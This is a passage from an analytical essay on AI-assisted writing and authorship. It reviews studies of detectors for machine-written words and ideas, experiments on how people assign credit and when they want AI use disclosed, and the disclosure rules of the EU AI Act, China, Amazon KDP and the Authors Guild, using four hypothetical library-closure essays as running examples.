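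A score of 0 means the article was no more surprising than the reference with all its facts in place. A score of 0.7 means 70 percent of the facts had to be removed to bring the article down to the reference's level of surprise.

One test article, about the arrest of six Venezuelan military and police officials, scored 0.7. The version of the method that looks for the most surprising facts removed details that somebody had to find out, such as an arrest in a parking lot in Guatire and a daughter's demand to know where her father was. The facts that remained included Nicolás Maduro's denial that he held political prisoners and his accusation that the opposition was fomenting violence, both of which a model could easily have supplied from the headline.

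Sharma and colleagues scored 100 human-written articles from a collection that dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. The median score was 0.7, compared with 0.0 for articles that the same model wrote from the same headlines. Rewording the human articles made little difference to their scores. When the model reduced them to bullet points and wrote them out again, which is close to what happened with the librarian's notes, they scored 1.0 as a group, the same as the originals. Articles translated into Korean and back scored 0.9.

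The method has more trouble with text that comes from other models or has been paraphrased. Articles that a different model, Qwen3-8B, wrote from the headlines scored 0.5 as a group. The reference model's own articles scored 0.6 after a program paraphrased them, although no person had added anything to either group. Sharma and colleagues blame traces of style that survive the extraction. The gap between paraphrased and original articles was 72 percent smaller with the fixed form for facts than with an earlier version of the method that only shortened the text. The researchers suggest using several models as evaluators. Without this, someone who doesn't know which model the shopkeeper used might conclude that half of the *picked output* was his.

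The results for other kinds of text are weaker. For 200 peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, the team used a cruder extraction that only shortened the text. The evaluating model's own reviews stood apart from every other group, but style could explain the difference. The same thing happened with 200 argumentative essays by school students. When the team extracted facts instead, the groups fell into roughly the same order as for news. The students' essays scored lower than the news articles. Sharma and colleagues think this is because students use fewer little-known facts.

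The nurse thought of every argument in her opinion piece, but she could get a low score if they are the usual arguments for keeping a library open. Sharma and colleagues say that a score is not proof of authorship and that nobody should use it to penalise a writer, since people can have ideas that a model would also have had. Individual scores are also rather unstable. The Venezuelan article scored 1.0 instead of 0.7 when the program removed facts in a fixed order.

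The baseline will also change as models improve. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 without access to search. A current model could find the library's visitor numbers in the council's budget paper, so the librarian would get less credit for looking them up, but it couldn't find the story of the neighbour who applied for jobs on the library's computers. This kind of measure increasingly gives credit for what people know from their own lives, which may be what a councillor wants from a letter, but it is a poor guide to how much work the letter took.

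### Which words came from the model

Anyone with a complete edit log can count the words the person typed. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT, includes the proportion of words in each final essay that the student typed. This measure can mislead. The nurse reviewed 62 changes one at a time, so she would score above 90 percent. If she had instead pasted in the model's corrected version of the whole essay, she would score 0, even though the text might be identical. The dataset therefore also includes the student's share of all additions and deletions, which counts deleting the model's text as the student's contribution. *NIRVANA* describes this second measure as an approximation of visible editing effort, not of thinking.

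Without a log, a detector has to infer the source of each word from the text. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first score each token based on how a language model would have continued the text at that point. A single token is weak evidence, because people also write "of the" where a model would, so the researchers average each score with those of its neighbours. Including more neighbours makes the average steadier, but near a change of author it mixes the two sources. Their program therefore adds neighbours only while the wider average remains compatible with the narrower ones.

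One test of a detector is how often it gives a randomly chosen machine token a higher score than a randomly chosen human token from the same document, where 0.5 would be guessing. On stories, news and essays in which models had continued human passages, one detector's median was between 0.84 and 0.89. On 1,445 real documents, whose writers could accept, reject or revise suggestions from GPT-3, its median was 0.765, so in a typical document it ranked almost a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round. Another detector, trained on labelled examples, did well on the artificial texts but no better than guessing on the real ones, where it scored 0.491.

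Whole sentences give a detector more evidence. *LA-CPD* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scores every sentence and looks for places where the scores shift and stay shifted. On stories and news articles containing passages by GPT-5.5, the method labelled 79.6 percent of the sentences correctly. Locating complete machine-written passages was harder. Its F1 score, which combines the share of passages it found with the share of its findings that were right, was 0.600 out of a possible 1. In documents written entirely by people, it still attributed about 9 percent of the sentences to a machine, which would be four or five sentences in a fifty-sentence essay like the nurse's. Yang and colleagues warn against using the results as the sole basis for academic sanctions or copyright decisions.

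Labelling every sentence as human or machine also hides how heavily a model edited it. *MixDetect* (2026) separates the scope of AI editing, meaning how much of the text the model changed, from its intensity, and multiplies them to get an overall magnitude. Two essays can have the same magnitude for different reasons. A model might have changed an article or a verb ending in most of the nurse's sentences, or replaced one paragraph completely and left the rest alone, and an editor would probably worry only about the replaced paragraph.

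### The librarian's ideas in the model's words

A perfect detector of wording would correctly label the *supplied points* essay as entirely machine-written, because the model wrote every sentence. The librarian could also correctly say that the claims and the evidence are his, but the detector could not verify this from the wording.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, try to detect the source of the ideas instead. They had language models reduce a million web documents to outlines, in which each item gives the role of a passage, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. The models then paraphrased the outlines to remove any wording left over from the documents. Nobody has a million documents with reliable labels for who thought of the ideas, so the team used labels from Pangram, the detector of machine-written text used in the newspaper study, and assumed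 that the words and ideas in each document came from the same source. They trained one detector, called IdeaLens, on the outlines and another on the full texts, using the same labels for both.

The detectors were tested on documents that models wrote from increasingly detailed plans. When the prompt contained only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9 percent of the results as AI. When it contained a full outline of a human-written document, IdeaLens flagged 6.8 percent. The rate dropped most sharply when the prompts began to include the content of the passages and not just their roles. When the outlines came from machine-written documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96 percent at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop.

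The team also tested the reverse case by having 17 computer science students and faculty members write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without reading the originals. The table shows the share of texts that IdeaLens and the latest version of Pangram each flagged as AI.

| Text | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes from a full human outline | 6.8% | 92.4% |
| Person writes from an AI outline | 68% | 8% |
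| The AI stories behind those outlines | 96% | 100% |
| Web pages from before ChatGPT | 0.01% | 0% |

The detector trained on full texts behaved like Pangram, flagging 86.5 percent of the documents written from full human outlines. The two detectors had the same labels, so the outlines must have caused the difference in their results.

IdeaLens would probably classify the librarian's essay as human, though less certainly than these figures suggest, because the test prompts told the model to add nothing to a complete, ordered outline, whereas he left the order and connections to the model. His specific evidence should help, since Rajendhran and colleagues found that their detector associates human ideas with details that affect the argument, sources a reader could look up and admitted drawbacks. It associates AI ideas with details that would fit any similar subject and claims that go beyond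 their evidence. It might therefore misclassify a resident's sincere statement that libraries are the heart of every community as an AI's idea.

In August 2026, Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended him, saying that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and that nobody could doubt this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Rajendhran and colleagues ran the piece through IdeaLens, which gave a 98.3 percent probability that the ideas came from AI. They note that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote it. Gigot also conflated genuine opinion with original argument. An author can genuinely hold an opinion even if a model thought of the arguments for it. IdeaLens, for its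 part, can't distinguish a person who copied an argument from a model from one who thought of an argument the model would also have produced.

It also has to give a single result for a whole document, and Rajendhran and colleagues concede that this doesn't suit texts whose ideas come from both the person and the model.

### Tracing one insight at a time

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, label individual sentences by the source of their insight. They collected 12,660 human-written peer reviews of 4,057 scientific papers and had three language models produce further versions. In one condition, a model received a paper and three to five criticisms from a human review of it, then expanded the criticisms into a complete review. GPT-4o then judged whether each sentence's meaning followed fully, partly or not at all from what the person had supplied.

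The librarian did almost exactly this. Depending on the model, 69 to 86 percent of the sentences in the reviews were hybrids, in which the model had developed a human point further. Only 7 to 27 percent were fully human in content, and 3 to 5 percent contained an insight that was entirely the model's. One sentence in the librarian's essay would be a hybrid because the word "despite" turned two of his facts into a suggestion about cause and effect. If his essay resembles these reviews, he supplied the starting point for nearly all of it but the complete thought in only a minority of sentences.

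Zou and colleagues then trained a detector to recover these labels from the finished review and the paper. Its F1 was between 92 and 94 percent on the original sentences. They suspected it was still relying on style, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the machine-written sentences as short, plain statements, and F1 fell to between 66 and 68 percent. Even this lower score may overstate the detector's ability, because they left the human-written reviews unchanged, and a detector could still recognise those by their style.

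GPT-4o classified 28.0 percent of the human insights as drawing on outside knowledge, such as earlier research, compared with 2.7 percent of the AI insights. It classified another 28.9 percent of the human insights and 11.1 percent of the AI ones as resting on a reviewer's own judgment. Most AI insights either repeated something in the paper or would have applied to almost any paper in the field. But the models received only the paper, and a model that could search the literature would probably bring in more outside knowledge, which might make this way of telling human and AI insights apart less reliable.

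The detector also depends heavily on the surrounding text. Its score was 0.96 when the sentences before and after had the same source as each other, and 0.53 when they had different sources. Replacing the neighbouring sentences with ones from an unrelated review made no difference as long as their source was the same, so the detector was mostly attributing each insight to the source of its neighbours. This is reasonable for a review that one person or one model wrote from start to finish, but it would fail almost everywhere in the *alternating draft*, where the teacher and the model rewrote each other's sentences thirty times.

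## How writers and readers assign authorship in experiments

A detector would fail on the *alternating draft*, but we can ask the teacher how much of the essay feels like hers and ask readers how much credit they would give her. Since 2022, researchers have asked several thousand people similar questions, mostly about short texts or imagined situations.

### Signing a postcard from New York

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, found that people often sign text they think belongs to a machine. In July 2022, thirty participants each produced four postcards to a friend, as if visiting New York. They wrote one themselves, and GPT-3 supplied the text of the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three versions, and had to accept the last as it was. Then they uploaded all four to a website with a blank field for the author's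 name.

Participants mostly said that postcards written with GPT-3 should belong to the AI. Their ownership ratings did not differ significantly between editing a postcard, choosing one and receiving one. But only six or seven of the thirty participants, depending on which of these they did, mentioned the AI in the author field.

Half of the participants in the postcard study used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on their own writing, but this made no detectable difference to whose text they thought the postcard was. In the experiment by Earp and colleagues about Robin's blog post, fine-tuning restored the credit that Robin lost by using a model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because everyone in the postcard study believed that the model had learned from their writing.

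In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 new participants two postcards each, one supposedly by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. Participants chose each postcard's authors from a list that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name. The AI was named by 71 participants and the human ghostwriter by 79.

The team concluded that people are more willing to credit a human ghostwriter, but a gap of eight people is weak evidence and may be due to chance. Their statistical test counts only participants who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. With these totals, the test statistic can't exceed 8, but the paper reports 31.92.

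The difference between the two studies is much larger. About a fifth of participants named the AI when given a blank field, and about three quarters did when given a list. The studies differed in other ways too, so the list may not explain the whole difference. Still, many people in the first study probably left the AI out more because they didn't think of it as something to put in an author field than because they wanted to hide it.

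Signing a postcard is also an odd test of authorship, because the signature shows a friend who is sending greetings. People don't usually assume that the sender of a birthday card wrote the verse inside. Of an author's six jobs, the one that matters most here is being the person whose view the text states. One participant described the AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". People can consistently believe this and also think that the words belong to the AI.

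### How much credit for which kind of help

A later study, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), examined credit in more detail by surveying 155 employees of a large technology company who had all used generative AI. Each imagined writing something at work with a partner, who was an AI system for about half of them and a colleague for the rest. They then said what authorship credit the partner should get for various kinds of help.

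The scale runs from −3, where the participant is the sole author, to +3, where the partner is the sole author. At −2 the partner gets an acknowledgment, at −1 the partner is a secondary author, and at 0 the two are equal authors. Several items closely resemble the library essays.

| What the partner does | Closest library essay | AI partner | Colleague | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
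| Corrects spelling and grammar | corrected draft | −2.74 | −2.15 | yes |
| Adds new ideas | none | −1.03 | −0.79 | no |
| Writes about as many paragraphs as the participant | alternating draft | −0.67 | −0.16 | yes |
| Turns the participant's notes into cohesive writing | supplied points | −0.04 | 0.17 | no |
| Writes the full text on request | picked output | 2.05 | 2.70 | yes |

On these averages, the nurse is the sole author of her essay, and the model is the main author of the shopkeeper's. The librarian and the model are equal authors, which conflicts with copyright law and all four philosophical accounts. But answers about notes varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.54 for an AI partner), so the average of about zero may combine people who would call the librarian the main author with people who would choose the model.

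A partner who wrote up the notes also got more credit than one who added new ideas. He and colleagues report that participants valued contributions of content more than contributions of form, such as improving the style. They count writing up notes as content, though much of that work is finding the words. People seem to give substantial credit for producing prose, even when someone else has supplied what it should say.

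The model got significantly less credit than the colleague for 11 of the 17 kinds of help. Participants' comments suggest several reasons. Some credited the person with starting the project, writing the prompt or deciding to publish. One wanted an author whom readers could contact, and another thought the point of attribution was to determine who gets paid. Participants also mentioned effort, but never the AI's.

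He et al. describe this pattern as a bias against AI. It is a bias if the same work deserves the same credit whoever does it. But people who see credit as a reward for effort, or as a way to find out whom to ask about a mistake, have a reason to credit a person and an AI differently.

Asking for the text also earned the person some credit. An AI scored 2.48 when it produced a complete text without being asked and 1.85 when it did so on request. When a colleague produced the text, being asked made no significant difference. By this result, the shopkeeper gets a little credit for his one-line prompt, though the model remains the main author.

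These employees may not be typical readers, since nearly a third developed, designed or studied generative AI at work. The survey also addressed participants as "you", which may have encouraged them to give themselves more of the credit.

### Credit that goes to nobody

He and colleagues used a scale on which any credit the AI doesn't get goes to the person. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues avoided this by having people rate the writer and the helper separately. Their 602 participants considered someone who wrote a short novel with a low, medium or high degree of help from either a person or an AI.

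The novelist's ratings for authorship, "creatorship" and responsibility depended on how much help the novelist had, but not on whether a person or an AI gave it. But a human helper got higher ratings than an AI that gave the same help.

So a novelist loses about as much authorship by relying on an AI as by relying on a person, but the AI gains less than a person would. Some of the authorship seems to go to nobody. Philosophers such as Irmak make a similar claim about AI-generated texts, although the participants rated degrees of authorship and didn't have to say that any passage lacked an author.

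The result for responsibility seems to differ from the result for Robin, whose blame didn't fall. This may be because "responsible for a novel" suggests having made it, whereas people blame Robin for publishing something harmful.

Participants also thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help. This makes sense if people think of disclosure as a way to thank someone rather than mainly as a warning about invented facts. In the second postcard study, a participant who wanted to credit human ghostwriters explained, "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"

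### Losing confidence while writing

In the postcard study, people who changed up to 30 words felt hardly more ownership than people who changed none. Ownership varied more in a longer task. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people each write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could finish the task alone and how much they trusted the model to help.

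On average, confidence fell by about 0.12 points per turn and trust rose by about 0.11, but most people's confidence stayed fairly stable. It fell by two points or more for 83 participants, and for another 33 it fell that much and then recovered. All three groups had started with about the same confidence.

After finishing, participants rated how much they felt like the author of the essay. Ratings were highest among those whose confidence had stayed stable, lower among those whose confidence had recovered, and lowest among those whose confidence had fallen. This last group's essays also contained more of the model's wording and ideas than the stable group's, so their lower ratings had some basis in the text.

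People whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than people whose confidence was stable. Those who recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence fell. Park and colleagues suggest that writers who ask for feedback still decide for themselves how to revise.

Asking for edits may plausibly weaken a writer's confidence, but the study can't show that it does, because people may also ask for edits when they have already lost confidence. Despite the paper's title, the team measured the sense of authorship only once, at the end, so we don't know whether it fell during the session or was low from the start.

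The results are hard to apply to the teacher. She took thirty turns, more than any participant in the study, and the average was fewer than five. She also kept rewriting what the model gave her, so she was both asking for edits and making the decisions.

### When readers want to know

Writers and readers may disagree about when AI use should be disclosed, even if they agree on what the model did. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people in the United States to imagine being either the reader or the writer of a text. Each participant considered one description of how the writer had used AI and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so any difference between the two groups' answers is unlikely to come from differences between the people in them.

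The descriptions varied in four respects:

- whether the writer could have produced something comparable without AI;
- how much effort the writer had put in;
- whether the writer had a definite plan and steered the AI towards it;
- whether the AI's text went into the final version with little or no editing.

Readers' odds of answering "yes" were about 2.6 times as high when the writer used the AI's text almost unchanged. They were about half as high when the writer could have written the text without AI, and 71 percent lower when the writer had steered the AI. Neither effort nor the text's purpose (evaluating the writer, teaching or entertaining) made a detectable difference.

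Fang and colleagues report that writers who had given the AI little direction had 79.7 percent lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. For example, if 80 percent of readers thought it necessary, only about 45 percent of these writers would. In the same statistical model, the gap almost disappears when the writer had steered the AI.

That happens mainly because steering reassures readers. Fang and colleagues also say that steering makes writers more inclined to disclose, but the estimated increase is small enough to be due to chance, and they report no separate test of it.

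The worst case for disclosure is therefore something like the *picked output*. The shopkeeper gave the model almost no direction and used its text unchanged. Readers would very much want to know this, but someone in his position is much less likely to see a need to disclose it. The librarian also used the model's text unchanged, but he steered it with fourteen notes, which nearly offsets the effect of the unchanged text on how much readers want disclosure.

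Effort may still matter to the councillor, who wants to know how much residents mind the closure. None of the three purposes in the study was to show how much someone minds about something.

News readers seem to want to know when journalists use AI. Fang and colleagues cite a survey by the organisation Trusting News in which 93.8 percent of more than 6,000 participants hoped journalists would disclose it.

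### What disclosure costs the writer

Readers who want writers to disclose AI use may still think less of those who do. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) tested how disclosure affects trust, covering tasks from communication and data analysis to art, and people such as professors and supervisors. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosure consistently lowered trust across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants.

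Datbot, a company blog, reports that the loss was 18 percent among investors who learned that AI had helped to make an advertisement, and 20 percent among clients of graphic designers. It doesn't give the scale behind these percentages, so they are hard to compare with other results.

Schilke and Reimann found this loss of trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments in which disclosing that AI had written a news article made people trust the article less. Those experiments concerned trust in a text, however, and a reader could lose trust in an article without thinking its publisher is dishonest.

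Trust fell even more when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. In their account for the University of Arizona, the researchers describe whether to disclose as a difficult choice for anyone who uses AI. How difficult it is depends on the chance of exposure, which the experiments didn't measure. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a writer by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15. A writer who cares only about being trusted would then do better on average by keeping quiet, unless the chance of exposure is greater than two thirds.

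None of this shows that readers are wrong to want disclosure. A used-car buyer wants to know about past accidents and will pay less for a car that has had one. Losing trust after disclosure may be partly reasonable in the same way, especially for a client who thought she was paying for a designer's own skill. A reader would have much less reason to distrust the nurse because a model had corrected her verb tenses.

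The researchers don't know whether the loss will fade as AI becomes more common, but attitudes to authorship have changed slowly so far. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* describes an international survey on computer-generated texts whose results changed only slightly between 2017–18 and 2024–25, although ChatGPT came out in between. Many respondents still connected authorship with human identity and intention, and many were unsure whether an AI could be an author.

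### What a byline leads readers to believe

Experiments like these can help settle whether a byline misleads people. If most readers want to know when a model's text was included unchanged, the librarian can't assume they will take his name to mean only that he supplied the arguments.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Most of the studies told people how a text was produced, then asked how they would assign credit or when they would want a disclosure. A more direct experiment would show readers an ordinary opinion piece with a byline and ask who they think chose the words, who thought of the arguments and who will correct a mistake. Their answers might well differ between a newspaper column, a scientific paper and a postcard.

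No survey can settle who deserves to be called the author. A poll in 1957 would probably have found that most readers credited Kennedy with writing *Profiles in Courage*. The result would have been good evidence of what his name on the cover led them to believe, but it would not have shown that he deserved the Pulitzer Prize. *What Makes Creation Human?* draws a related distinction, saying that people may experience an AI as a partner even if it is not an author in the legal or ethical sense.

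Still, what readers believe affects what a writer can honestly sign. If newspaper readers came to expect that a model might have drafted any opinion piece, the librarian's byline would no longer mislead them about who chose the words, even though he wrote none of them.

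## What disclosure rules ask for, and what they should ask for

Until newspaper readers expect that, the librarian can avoid misleading them by saying that a model wrote his sentences. Some rules would require him to. The European Union and China have labelling laws, Amazon requires authors who publish through it to report AI-generated text, and the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses a mark for books that people wrote themselves. The rules differ in when they require disclosure, what it must include and who receives it, so an essay that needs a label under one rule may not need one under another.

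### Europe's rule for text of public interest

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on "matters of public interest", must tell readers that AI generated or manipulated it. The label must be visible when readers first come across the text, but it doesn't have to explain what a person contributed.

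Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), informing the public includes communicating opinions, and matters of public interest include local ones. The Commission gives the example of an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, so an opinion piece on closing the town library would almost certainly be covered. Fantasy novels and private correspondence are not covered.

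The publisher can leave out the label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it. A person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility, which the European Commission explains as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar or glancing over the draft isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if a model changes the substance after the editor has signed off. The public should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

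So the duty to label a text arises from where its words came from, but it can be lifted if someone is accountable for the text. Suppose a newspaper editor phones the library to check the shopkeeper's figure for the children, corrects it, cuts the invented girl by the radiator and accepts responsibility for the piece. The newspaper could then print the *picked output* without a label, even if a model had written nearly every word.

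The rule may not apply to the four residents. The Act doesn't cover people who use AI for a "personal non-professional activity", which may well describe a retired nurse writing about her own library. The newspaper didn't decide to use the AI. The Commission says that someone who merely passes on other people's AI content has no duty to label it, though its examples are online platforms and broadcasters rather than newspapers that edit what they print. It is therefore possible that neither the writer nor the newspaper would have to label a private citizen's AI-written letter.

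The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the content and left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The duty to label texts didn't depend on formal adoption. It depends on the publication date, so an essay that a model wrote in July needs a label if a website published it in September, but not if it was published before 2 August. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses.

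In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission announced a voluntary code that gives publishers a recognised way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The code includes three icons: one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that leads to further information. Publishers who rely on the exemption must document how they review texts. Media companies that sign may apply their existing editorial procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

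Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark output in machine-readable form. Those with systems already on the market had extra time to comply, until 2 December 2026. A publisher can't rely on such a mark instead of a label, because readers can't see it.

### China's labels

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover any text "generated or synthesized using AI technology", whatever its subject. People who publish such text on an online platform must declare it to the platform and use its labelling function. The platform then shows readers a notice beside the post.

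The wording of the notice depends on the platform's evidence. If the file carries hidden data identifying it as AI-generated, the platform tells readers that it is. If there is no such data but the user has declared AI use, the platform tells them the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it says it suspects the content is AI-generated. Paul, Weiss point out that free-form text can't carry such hidden data. Someone who pastes in a model's essay and declares it would therefore get the notice that it *may* be AI-generated, although she knows it is.

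Companies that generate text also have labelling duties. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an analysis of the first ten months of the rules, explains that these companies must always add hidden labels. They need to add visible ones only where the public might be confused, but the rules don't clearly define when that is. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the company must explain the user's duty to label it and must keep the logs for at least six months.

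The Chinese measures contain no exemption for human review. If the librarian checked every word and signed the essay, he would still have to declare that a model generated it. Whether a text must be declared therefore depends only on where it came from. But the measures set no threshold for how much help from a model makes a text "generated", so it is unclear whether the nurse would have to declare her 62 corrections.

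In practice, the system depends heavily on what users choose to declare. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that the regulator chose not to make detection mandatory, to keep costs down. According to Yu, the official in charge, labelling has spread quickly and left less room for disinformation. OCPL is less positive, noting that many AI videos still circulate without labels and that people who say they wrote their own posts, following popular templates, complain that platforms have flagged them as AI. The law journal article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* points out that the measures provide no remedy for a wrong label, a flaw that is especially serious for these users.

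Official enforcement figures don't measure how many writers comply with disclosure rules. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the authorities removed more than 5.61 million items in one campaign. That campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material and impersonation, among other things, and a correctly labeled post can still break those rules.

### Amazon's line between generated and assisted

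Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, require authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, images and translations. The guidelines count text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors don't have to report AI-assisted text, which they wrote themselves, using AI only for ideas or to edit, refine or check it.

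Amazon's distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated text depends more on who wrote the first draft than on who chose the final words. If a novelist writes a chapter and has a model improve every sentence, the definitions, read literally, make the chapter AI-assisted, even though the finished wording is mostly the model's. A chapter that a model drafts and a novelist then rewrites sentence by sentence counts as AI-generated, even though the wording is mostly hers. At some point "improving" a chapter presumably becomes creating a new one, but Amazon gives no threshold.

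Amazon's rule applies even when a person supplied the ideas. If the nurse wrote a book in her first language and had a model translate it, she would have to report it to Amazon. The European Commission, by contrast, says an AI-supported translation of a human-written article needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

Amazon's KDP guidelines require authors to disclose AI-generated content to Amazon, but not to buyers. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon issues new AI guidelines for its KDP platform* reported this when Amazon introduced the rule in 2023. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), from a vendor of writing software, compared 94 archived copies with the live page and found the AI section unchanged since 20 September 2023. In 2026, Amazon did change its limit on new titles, which is now two per format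 each week. This limit slows mass production without anyone having to work out who wrote what.

### A mark for human-written books

The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark labels human writing instead of AI use. To put it on a book, an author must verify her identity, register the title and sign an agreement that people wrote the text. According to the *Human Authored FAQ*, AI may have generated or modified only a trifling amount of the text. Using AI to correct errors in single words is allowed, but having it rewrite full sentences makes the book ineligible. The Guild took this threshold from the U.S. Copyright Office's rule for disclaiming AI text.

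The definition concerns only the words, but the Authors Guild has found it hard to leave ideas out. Its original terms allowed AI for "brainstorming" and "outlining". After authors complained, the Guild removed both words, explaining in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity and shape the whole manuscript. The FAQ now allows outlining with AI "only at a very high level". It says that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the spirit of the mark, even if no AI text appears in the book. A book developed this way could apparently still meet the definition.

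The Society of Authors handles the mark for books published in Britain, and Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that almost 3,000 Canadian writers can now use it. Entangled Text says the Canadian terms permit AI for research and outlining, so the mark may not mean quite the same thing in every country.

### One essay, different labels

To apply these rules to the four essays, we can suppose that the residents are professional columnists who published the essays on their own pages on an online platform, without a newspaper editor. Amazon's rule and the Guild's mark apply only to books, so we can also suppose that each resident produced a short book in the same way.

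| | EU: label for readers? | China: declaration to the platform? | Amazon: report to the company? | Human Authored mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected draft | probably not | unclear | no | yes |
| Supplied points | yes, unless his check counts as a full review | yes | yes | no |
| Picked output | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alternating draft | yes, unless she also checks the facts | yes | yes | no |

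The nurse probably doesn't have to label her text in Europe. She knew her subject and reviewed every change. If she also checked her facts and accepts editorial responsibility, the exemption covers her even if 62 small corrections count as "manipulating" a text. They probably don't, since the Act doesn't require AI providers to mark the results of standard editing.

The librarian may have a better claim to the European exemption than the teacher. He knew about libraries and checked the figures, although he missed what the word "despite" implied. The teacher shaped her essay's argument and prose and read it twice, but she didn't check any facts, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. Because the exemption depends on how carefully someone has checked a text, a person who wrote none of it can qualify.

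If the teacher had taken her whole argument from the model but written every sentence herself, Amazon would not require her to report using it. Her text would probably meet the Guild's definition too.

### How many writers disclose

Research letters on submissions to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals found that between 3.3 and 5.7 percent of authors disclosed AI use. These are shares of all submitting authors, including those who used no AI, so they aren't compliance rates. If one author in five had used AI, a disclosure rate of 5.7 percent would mean at most 29 percent of users disclosed it. If half had used it, the figure would be about 11 percent.

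The newspaper study by Russell and colleagues comes closer to a compliance rate because it started with articles that a detector had flagged for AI use. Only 3.5 percent of them disclosed any. Some of the writers may not have been required to disclose it, and the detector can be wrong, but a few detector errors can't explain such a low disclosure rate.

For books, there are estimates of AI use but hardly any of disclosure. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least 50 percent AI-generated. *A study of nearly 15,000 self-published Amazon books* (Kalau, 2026), apparently about the same research, reports that books with heavy AI content make up a fifth of the catalogue and earn about one in eight sales dollars. Authors have to disclose AI use only to Amazon, so nobody can tell from the books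 how many did.

Writers have reasons not to disclose that they used AI, since disclosure makes readers trust them less and they may not be found out. But some may fail to disclose because the question is too general. A doctor who had a model tidy up her English may not think of this as "using AI", although the ICMJE's rule covers help with writing. She might answer a more specific question differently, and which question to ask depends on what the disclosure is for.

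### Reporting who produced the wording

The Authors Guild thinks books with significant AI-generated text should carry a label, and says it has campaigned for legislation since 2023. Fang and colleagues found that readers also seem to want a label when a writer has used a model's text almost unchanged. Portmore proposes putting AI text in quotation marks, which would show readers which words came from the model.

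A writer can also usually report accurately who chose the wording. The librarian and the shopkeeper each know that they wrote none of the sentences.

A rule that asks "Did you use AI?" can penalise people who write in a second language. If the nurse needed a model to correct her verb tenses and a colleague who grew up speaking English didn't, only the nurse has to say yes. She may lose some readers' trust, although her argument is as much her own as her colleague's is.

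A threshold solves the problem for the nurse but not for everyone. Amazon excuses editing, and the Guild allows corrections of single words. But a writer with weaker English may need a model to recast whole sentences, and she then loses the right to the Guild's mark. If she paid a human editor to do the same work, she could keep the mark, because the Guild's definition excludes only text from AI. That is consistent with what the mark certifies, but it's hard on writers who can't afford an editor.

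I don't think this objection defeats the case for reporting who chose the wording. Readers of a poem or a personal essay care who chose the words, and a writer who had a lot of help can explain why. "English is my second language, and a model corrected my grammar" is unlikely to shock a reasonable reader. The objection is a strong argument against a yes-or-no label that puts the nurse and the shopkeeper in the same category.

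### Reporting who produced the ideas

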